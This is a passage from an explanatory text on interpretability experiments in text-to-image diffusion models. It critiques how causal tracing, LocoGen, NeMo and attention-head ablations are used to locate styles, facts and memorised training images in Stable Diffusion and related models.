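Transplanting states from two kinds of donor run can show whether an existing token matters because of what its states contain or only because it is present. The researcher replaces the template tokens' states in an apple run, block by block, first with states from an apple run with a different seed and then, in a separate test, with states from a banana run. The existing experiment used only banana states. If both replacements damage the picture equally, the generator depends on states that match the current picture, whatever the object. If only the banana states damage it, the template tokens carry information about the object that later computation uses.

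## Deciding whether an effect shows where something is stored

An ablation alone can't show that a generator stores something in a module, such as Van Gogh's style or a copy of a training photograph, though researchers often conclude this when switching off the module changes the picture. Ablation tests necessity, meaning whether the generator needs the module while everything else works normally. To test sufficiency, or whether the module is enough to bring an effect back after the generator has lost it, the researcher corrupts the prompt so that the style disappears, then copies one module's activation from a normal run into the corrupted run.

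### Two toy networks

Suppose modules A and B each output 1 when the prompt asks for a red cube and 0 when the prompt is corrupted. One network draws the cube red if either module outputs 1, and the other does so only if both do:

either suffices: y = max(a, b)
both needed: y = min(a, b)

| Run | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | red | red |
| A removed | red | not red |
| Prompt corrupted | not red | not red |
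| Prompt corrupted, A restored | red | not red |

Suppose two modules, A and B, contribute to an output. If either one is enough to produce it, removing A has no effect, but restoring A alone after removing both brings the output back. If both are needed, removing A eliminates the output, and restoring A alone has no effect. A researcher who runs only one of these tests will therefore miss A's role in one of the two cases.

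With more modules, the removal and restoration tests can both miss the modules that produce an effect. Suppose the cube is red when at least k of n modules output 1. Removing r modules destroys the colour only if r > n − k, and restoring r modules after removing all n brings it back only if r ≥ k. With n = 3 and k = 2, removing or restoring a single module changes nothing, even though the colour depends entirely on these three modules. Detecting their effect requires removing or restoring at least two at a time.

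A module can also pass both tests without storing anything. If A produces the colour signal and B passes it on, removing either one destroys the colour and restoring either one brings it back. The tests show that B helps carry the signal to the picture, but not that the signal originates there.

### Restoring single layers in Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted the restoration test from research on language models, where it is called causal tracing. They added random noise to the embedding of the words that carried an attribute, such as "Van Gogh" for style. For each of 70 U-Net layers, they then generated the picture again with that layer's activation copied from the normal run at every denoising step. They counted a layer as causal if the CLIP score between the picture and the original prompt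 rose above a threshold, which they set using human ratings on ten prompts per attribute.

Many layers could restore an attribute, especially in the second half of the U-Net, and the set of layers differed between objects, style, colour and action. The first self-attention layer could restore only style. Most of the causal layers were self-attention or convolutional layers. The cross-attention layers, where the text enters, mostly could not restore any attribute. The exception was cross-attention in the middle block, which could restore actions. Basu and colleagues concluded that knowledge is distributed over the U-Net.

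A simpler explanation is that the copied activations contained the picture itself. After a few steps of the normal run, the latent already shows a painting in Van Gogh's style, so copying a layer's activations at every step may transfer that painting, much as *ReFlex* transfers features between pictures. Basu and colleagues also added noise to the entire text embedding and found that restoring certain layers still brought back something close to the original picture. They take this to mean that active causal layers can bypass the text, but the result is also consistent with the layers carrying a copy of the picture.

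A researcher can separate the two explanations by changing where the clean activation comes from. At each step of the corrupted run, the researcher can pass the current latent through the network again with the normal prompt and copy the layer's activation from that pass. The activation then includes the layer's response to the words "Van Gogh" but nothing from a finished Van Gogh picture. Layers that still restored the style would be better candidates for supplying it.

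When several layers can each restore the picture, they could be parallel copies or links in one chain. In a follow-up study, the researchers reason that editing Stable Diffusion 2.1 would require changing all the causal layers, because each can restore the picture independently. This is true if the layers are parallel copies, but if they form a chain, changing one link is enough. Ablating the causal layers one at a time in a normal run would help distinguish these cases.

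### Modules that suppress a concept

Some modules may suppress a concept instead of adding it to the picture. In a network with y = a − b, removing B makes the cube redder, and restoring B in a corrupted run makes it less red. A search only for modules that reduce redness when removed, or only for modules that increase it when restored, will miss B.

The scoring in the 2023 study can miss layers that suppress a concept. Basu and colleagues define a layer's effect as the absolute difference between the CLIP scores of the restored and corrupted pictures. In practice, they rank layers by the restored picture's score alone, because the corrupted score is the same for every layer. But this also drops the absolute value. If the corrupted picture scores 0.20 and restoring two different layers gives 0.26 and 0.16, the definition assigns effects of 0.06 and 0.04. The ranking puts the second layer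 near the bottom, as if it had no effect. Reporting the signed difference for every layer would reveal possible suppressors. The researcher could then confirm them by removing them from a normal run and checking that the concept becomes stronger.

### The single site in the text encoder

In the text encoder, by contrast, restoring the first of the 12 self-attention layers at the subject's last token, such as "Gogh", repaired the picture for all four attributes. Restoring anything else in the encoder did not. The encoder runs once, before any picture exists, so the copied activation can't contain one.

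The first self-attention layer may stand out partly because the noise reaches it first. Restoring that layer's output corrects the signal before the remaining layers process it. Restoring the eighth layer's output corrects only what that layer adds and leaves what the first seven added corrupted. Adding the noise after the sixth block instead would test this explanation. If the causal site then moved to the seventh block, the method would be finding whichever layer comes first after the noise.

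An editing experiment gives the site some independent support. The researchers changed the layer's output matrix W so that it treated one phrase like another, for example "Van Gogh" like "painting". With k_i as the matrix's normal input for the old phrase and v_i as its normal output for the new one, they minimised

Σ ‖Wk_i − v_i‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

where the second term keeps W close to the original matrix W₀. The solution takes under a second to compute. Editing the first layer removed styles and objects, and the same edit in any of the other 11 layers did not. It could also update facts: for a prompt about the President of the United States, the CLIP score with the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score with the new answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

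The edit shows that the first layer is a good place to control what the word does, but not that Van Gogh's style is stored there. The style disappears because the edited encoder sends the U-Net roughly the vector for "painting". The U-Net's weights are unchanged, so it could presumably still produce the style if it received the old vector.

### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a single causal state in its text encoder too, but SDXL and DeepFloyd did not. The researchers found that about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, but found no strong causal layer in DeepFloyd's.

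The toy networks suggest why the single state might disappear. SDXL joins the outputs of two CLIP encoders. If the U-Net needs a clean subject from both, restoring one layer in one encoder will fail even if each encoder has a causal site. In that case, restoring the first self-attention layer in both at once would reveal the sites. DeepFloyd uses T5, which can spread a subject's meaning over several tokens, so restoring one of them may not be enough. The missing states in DeepFloyd's U-Net could likewise mean that several layers have to be restored together.

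Since tracing no longer worked for every model, the researchers used a different test called LocoGen. They gave a few adjacent cross-attention layers a different prompt and left the original prompt in the rest. For example, two layers would receive "a house in the style of a painting" while the others received "a house in the style of Van Gogh". For each group size, they tried every position in the network, and they looked for the smallest group that changed the CLIP score enough.

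| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | layer 8 | layer 6 | layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | layer 8 | layer 8 | layer 7 |
| SDXL | layer 45 | layer 15 | layer 45 |

The table gives the first layer of each group. The groups have two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, two or three in version 2.1 and three to five in SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers. The paper gives both three and five as the group size for facts in SDXL. Five people compared 132 pairs of normal and altered pictures, and 92.58% of their judgements confirmed that the attribute had changed. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, had the same sites as the original. The researchers infer that the sites depend more on the architecture than on the training data, but fine-tuning may have left an existing arrangement in place. Training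 the same architecture twice from scratch would be a better test.

In DeepFloyd, the layers that controlled the picture depended on the prompt. They were layers 6 onwards for "the British Monarch" and layers 12 onwards for "the President of the United States". Averaging over many prompts could have hidden this difference, or given a set of layers that was right for none of them.

LocoGen tested something different from the earlier causal tracing experiment, which found cross-attention layers mostly unimportant, so the two results need not conflict. Causal tracing restored one cross-attention layer while all the others still received a noisy prompt, and that was not enough. LocoGen changed the prompt in two or more layers while all the others still received the right one, and the style disappeared. A group of layers that is necessary but not sufficient would produce both results, as in the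 toy network that needs both modules.

LocoGen's measure also mixes the two questions. For style and objects, the researchers looked for a fall in the image's CLIP score with the original prompt, which tests whether the image needs those layers to receive the attribute. For facts, they looked for a rise in the score with the new prompt, which tests whether a few layers are enough to impose a new answer despite the rest of the network. Measuring both scores for every attribute would show whether the two tests identify the same layers.

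"A painting" brings in content of its own, as does any replacement taken from another prompt. Trying several replacements, including an empty prompt, would show how much the choice of layers depends on the replacement.

The search covered only groups of adjacent layers. SDXL has 68 groups of three adjacent layers, but 54,740 groups of three if the layers don't have to be adjacent. If two distant layers could each supply the style, changing a group that contained only one of them would leave the other intact, and the group would have to grow until it covered both.

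The researchers then edited the key and value matrices of the layers they had found. This worked in the Stable Diffusion models, OpenJourney and SDXL but not in DeepFloyd, even though LocoGen had found controlling layers in that model too. They attribute the failure to the edit, which changes only the response to the subject's last token, while DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, also puts essential information into later tokens. So a failed edit doesn't show that the location is wrong, because the edit may miss part of the signal that arrives there.

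### The same test in a diffusion transformer

LocoGen needs changes before it can work in an MMDiT. Text states inserted from another prompt at block 20 would continue through the text stream, so the experiment would test every block from 20 onwards.

To test blocks 20 to 24 alone, the researcher can run the other prompt through the network on the same latent and save its text keys and values from those blocks. In the main run, the image tokens attend to the saved keys and values in those blocks, while the original text stream continues unchanged. In FLUX, the researcher also needs to replace the pooled prompt vector in those blocks. The image tokens will still carry the altered content into later blocks, as they do in a U-Net.

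The head transplant that turned an apple into a banana in Qwen-Image tested sufficiency. A necessity test would remove the same heads from a normal apple run, or replace their activations with averages, and check whether the apple disappears. The pruning experiment on that model chose its heads by other criteria and started later in the run, so it doesn't show whether these heads are necessary.

### NeMo: switching off neurons behind a copied image

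Memorised training images seem to be a clearer case of storage than styles are. Given some captions from its training data, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces the original picture almost exactly, whatever the seed. Researchers call this verbatim memorisation. In template memorisation, the model reproduces only parts of the picture, such as the background.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible, using 500 captions known to cause either kind of copying. They defined a neuron as a single output channel of a cross-attention value matrix, and searched the first half and middle of the U-Net. To measure copying, they compared the network's predictions at the first denoising step across different seeds, since these are unusually similar when a caption triggers a memorised picture.

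NeMo first switches off neurons whose activation is far from its usual value on ordinary captions, adding more until the similarity falls below 0.428. It then switches them back on, layer by layer and then one at a time, and keeps off only those that would raise the similarity above that threshold if switched back on.

A median of 4 neurons remained for verbatim captions and 21 for template captions. For 28 verbatim captions, only one neuron remained. In the verbatim cases, switching off the selected neurons lowered the SSCD similarity between the generated and training pictures from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. The generated pictures fit the prompt about as well as before. The matched control and the new seeds in the final test make this good evidence that the chosen neurons are necessary for reproducing the training picture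 when the model receives the original caption.

The count of neurons is harder to interpret, because it can depend on the order of the search. In an invented example, the similarity is 0.2 with three neurons off, and each neuron adds 0.1 when switched back on. Switching on the first gives 0.3 and switching on the second gives 0.4, both below the threshold, so NeMo removes them from the list. Switching on the third gives 0.5, so that neuron stays off and becomes the only "memorisation neuron". In another order, a different neuron would be left, although all three contribute equally.

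If a single neuron remains, switching it off is therefore enough to stop the copying, but other neurons may also contribute. Repeating the second stage in many random orders would show whether the same neuron remains each time.

Some of the neurons were also linked to more than one picture. Two neurons in the first value layer together accounted for memorising 17% of the verbatim captions, and one is associated with pictures of people, the other with several podcast covers. A neuron shared by many pictures can hardly hold all the details of each by itself.

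Hintersdorf and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out. They searched only the value layers in cross-attention, because the text enters there. When they switched off neurons in the convolutional layers, the copying continued. This could mean that those layers don't store the pictures, or that many of them store the pictures redundantly.

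### Other inputs that lead to the same picture

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), several of whom developed NeMo, dispute that memorisation is local. They removed the weights chosen by NeMo or by Wanda, a pruning method that ranks individual weights by their size and the activations they receive. The original captions then mostly stopped producing the training pictures, but other inputs still could, so the pictures were still stored in the model and the pruning had only blocked one way of reaching them.

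They also took 100 inputs that all led to the same memorised picture, started from the same noise, and measured how far apart the activations were at the first step. The distances were about as large as those between the activations for captions of 100 different memorised pictures. If one small set of activations were responsible for each picture, inputs that led to the same picture should have produced more similar activations.

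This argument is weaker for the value layers that NeMo searches, because different text vectors will usually produce different values there regardless of what happens in the rest of the network. The computations could differ at these layers and still use a common location later. Kowalczuk and colleagues extended the comparison to all layers of the U-Net and found similar results, which is better evidence against a common location.

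They then checked whether the pruning methods would choose the same weights for different inputs that lead to the same picture. They measured agreement as the number of weights chosen for both inputs divided by the number chosen for either. For Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer, which contains most of the neurons NeMo chose, and above 0.8 in all the others. NeMo's higher figures are partly due to the scoring rule, which counts a layer as perfect agreement if the method chooses nothing there for either input, as NeMo did in layers 2, 6 and 7 of the seven.

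The two methods also chose different parts of the network for the same pictures. NeMo found neurons in four of its seven layers, while Wanda found weights in all the layers it searched. They could not have chosen the same weights, because NeMo works on the value matrices of cross-attention and Wanda works on the feed-forward layers of the same blocks. The disagreement shows that both lists are incomplete, but it doesn't show that either is wrong.

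Fine-tuning all the network's weights removed the pictures much more reliably, while fine-tuning with small added matrices did not. Kowalczuk and colleagues take this as evidence that memorisation is spread through the network. But changing all the weights would also work if the pictures were stored in one unknown place.

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with some checks on version 2.0. Developers of newer models removed more duplicates from the training data, and there is no comparably large public list of captions that trigger copies in those models.

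### Attention heads: memorised pictures and dominant concepts

Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, compared memorisation with a different failure. For the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", Stable Diffusion 1.4 reliably draws the castle and rarely a coaster. They collected 300 such prompts, in which one concept suppresses another, and used 500 memorised captions for comparison. Then they disabled one cross-attention head at a time for the whole run and checked whether the failure went away:

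| Failure | Model | Prompts for which disabling some head worked |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised picture | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 388 of 500 (77.6%) |
| Dominant concept | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 136 of 300 (45.3%) |
| Dominant concept | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 36 of 300 (12.0%) |

Jeong and Lee conclude that memorisation tends to depend on a few heads, while dominance is spread over many. Their criterion makes the first claim uncertain. A prompt counts if disabling at least one head, on its own, breaks the copy, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers with eight heads each. If each of the 128 attempts had only a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, 72% of the prompts would count. The number of successful heads per prompt would be more informative. One success would suggest that the copy depends on a specific head, while fifty would suggest that almost any disturbance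 breaks it.

The two failures also have different conditions for success. A memorised caption counts as fixed when the new picture looks different enough from both the training picture and the unaltered output. For dominance, the picture must change and a score based on questions about both concepts must fall below 36. With c₁ and c₂ as the number of "yes" answers to five questions about the castle and five about the coaster, the score is

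100 × c₁(5 − c₂) / 25

This score falls to zero if the castle disappears, even if no coaster replaces it, so some of the 136 successes could be pictures with neither concept. Counting only pictures that contain both concepts would be a clearer test for heads that suppress the coaster.

They disabled a head by multiplying its attention scores by 0.00001 before the softmax, which makes all the scores nearly zero. The head then attends almost equally to every text token and still outputs an average of their values. This tests whether the head has to select particular tokens, not whether the network needs the head's output.

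Further tests disabled random pairs and triples of heads within one layer. For memorised captions, disabling more heads changed more pictures, and few were badly degraded. For dominance in Stable Diffusion 1.4, disabling more heads mainly degraded the picture, and in version 2.1 most pictures still had the same problem. These results don't depend on finding one head that happens to work, so they are better evidence that the two failures differ. They don't show that memorisation depends on a few heads, because disabling more heads would also help if many of them contributed a little. If a single head among eight were critical, it would be in 12.5% of random choices of one head, 25% of pairs and 37.5% of triples. Comparing the measured success rates with these percentages would test the claim.

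### Locating memorisation in a few shallow heads

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, make the strongest claim that memorisation is located in particular heads. They score each head at the first denoising step as one minus the cosine similarity between its attention maps with the prompt and with an empty prompt. For memorised captions, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers (0 to 3) have unusually high scores, while the scores for ordinary captions are more even.

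Copying, measured with SSCD, fell steadily as the three highest-scoring heads in each of these layers were scaled down. Scaling down three random heads per layer reduced copying moderately, and scaling down the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect.

The low-scoring heads are a weak control because they barely respond to the prompt, so removing them is unlikely to change anything that depends on the prompt. The high-scoring heads respond most, so scaling them down also weakens the prompt's overall influence. Adding random words to the caption weakens that influence too, and it reduces copying. A stricter control would use other heads whose removal changes the network's prediction by the same amount.

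For their finished method, Lian and colleagues remove only part of each selected head's output. If H is the output with the prompt and R is the difference between H and the output with an empty prompt, they subtract the component of H that points along R:

H′ = H − (⟨H, R⟩ / ‖R‖²) R

They applied this to different groups of the 16 cross-attention layers:

| Layers changed | SSCD, version 1.4 | CLIP score, version 1.4 | SSCD, version 2.0 |
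|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5122 | 0.3009 | 0.6306 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.1578 | 0.2590 | 0.2662 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.4260 | 0.2690 | 0.3978 |
| 8 to 11 | 0.4412 | 0.2934 | 0.6165 |
| 12 to 15 | 0.3962 | 0.2969 | 0.6264 |
| 4 to 15 | 0.2175 | 0.1925 | 0.3697 |
| All | 0.0690 | 0.1738 | 0.1463 |

The first four layers have the largest effect of any group of four in both models, and changing them reduces prompt-following less than changing the other 12 does. But changing layers 4 to 15 also lowered SSCD in version 1.4, by 0.2947 compared with 0.3544 for the first four. If memorisation were stored only in the first four layers, changing the others should have left most of the copying intact.

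These two reductions add up to 0.6491, while changing all the layers lowers SSCD by only 0.4432. Changing either group can therefore stop much of the same copying, as happens when copying depends on both. Part of the effect of changing layers 4 to 15 is probably general damage, since the CLIP score falls to 0.1925. Even so, the table is better evidence that the early layers are the most efficient place to interrupt copying than that the pictures are stored there.

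Other results suggest that the heads are at least relevant. Within the first four layers, the selected heads contain 77.14% of the neurons that NeMo had identified, whereas three of eight heads chosen at random would contain 37.5% on average. Two quite different searches therefore found overlapping parts of the network, although they could share a bias because both look for an unusually strong response to the caption. The method also left the CLIP score almost unchanged on 500 ordinary captions (0.3386 before and 0.3390 after), so general damage is a less likely explanation for the result in the first four layers.

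The evidence for diffusion transformers is much weaker. In Stable Diffusion 3, only 32 of the 500 captions gave an SSCD score above 0.30, and those 32 averaged 0.3372, less than half of the 0.7 that Kowalczuk and colleagues require for a copy. The method lowered the average to 0.2221, but adding random words to the caption lowered it almost as much, to 0.2252. Lian and colleagues say the test shows that their method can be applied to such models but doesn't explain how the models memorise.

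### Does stopping a copy show where it was?

The memorisation studies conflict less than their titles suggest. NeMo and the head ablations show that, with the original caption, the model needs a few components early in the network to reproduce the memorised picture. *Finding Dori* shows that some other inputs can produce the picture without those components. Both findings can be true if the original caption triggers the copy through a few components, but the information needed to draw the picture is stored later in the network or in many places. The results do conflict with the stronger claim that switching off those neurons or heads removes the picture from the model.

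The edits to styles and facts have the same limitation. Redirecting "Van Gogh" to "painting" in the text encoder, or in a few cross-attention layers, shows that the word's influence passes through the edited matrices. Testing paraphrases, descriptions of the style without the name, and the painter's name in another language would show which other prompts can still produce the style. If any of them can, the edit changed the effect of the name, but the ability to paint in that style remains elsewhere in the model.

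Storage is a claim about weights, while most of these experiments change activations, which show where information passes during a run. A more direct test would start with a model whose history is known. Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 2,500 captioned pictures for 500 epochs to induce memorisation. With the original and fine-tuned versions of such a model, a researcher can exchange the weights of one group of layers at a time:

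| Exchange | Question |
|---|---|
| Put the fine-tuned weights of these layers into the original model | Are the changes in these layers enough to produce the copies? |
| Put the original weights of these layers into the fine-tuned model | Are the changes in these layers needed for the copies? |

If the early value matrices alone made the original model produce the copies, that would be strong evidence that the new information is stored there. If they were needed but not enough, they would more likely be part of the route the information takes through the model. Fine-tuning on a small set may store pictures differently from the original training, so a clear answer for the fine-tuned model might not hold for pictures learned in the original training.
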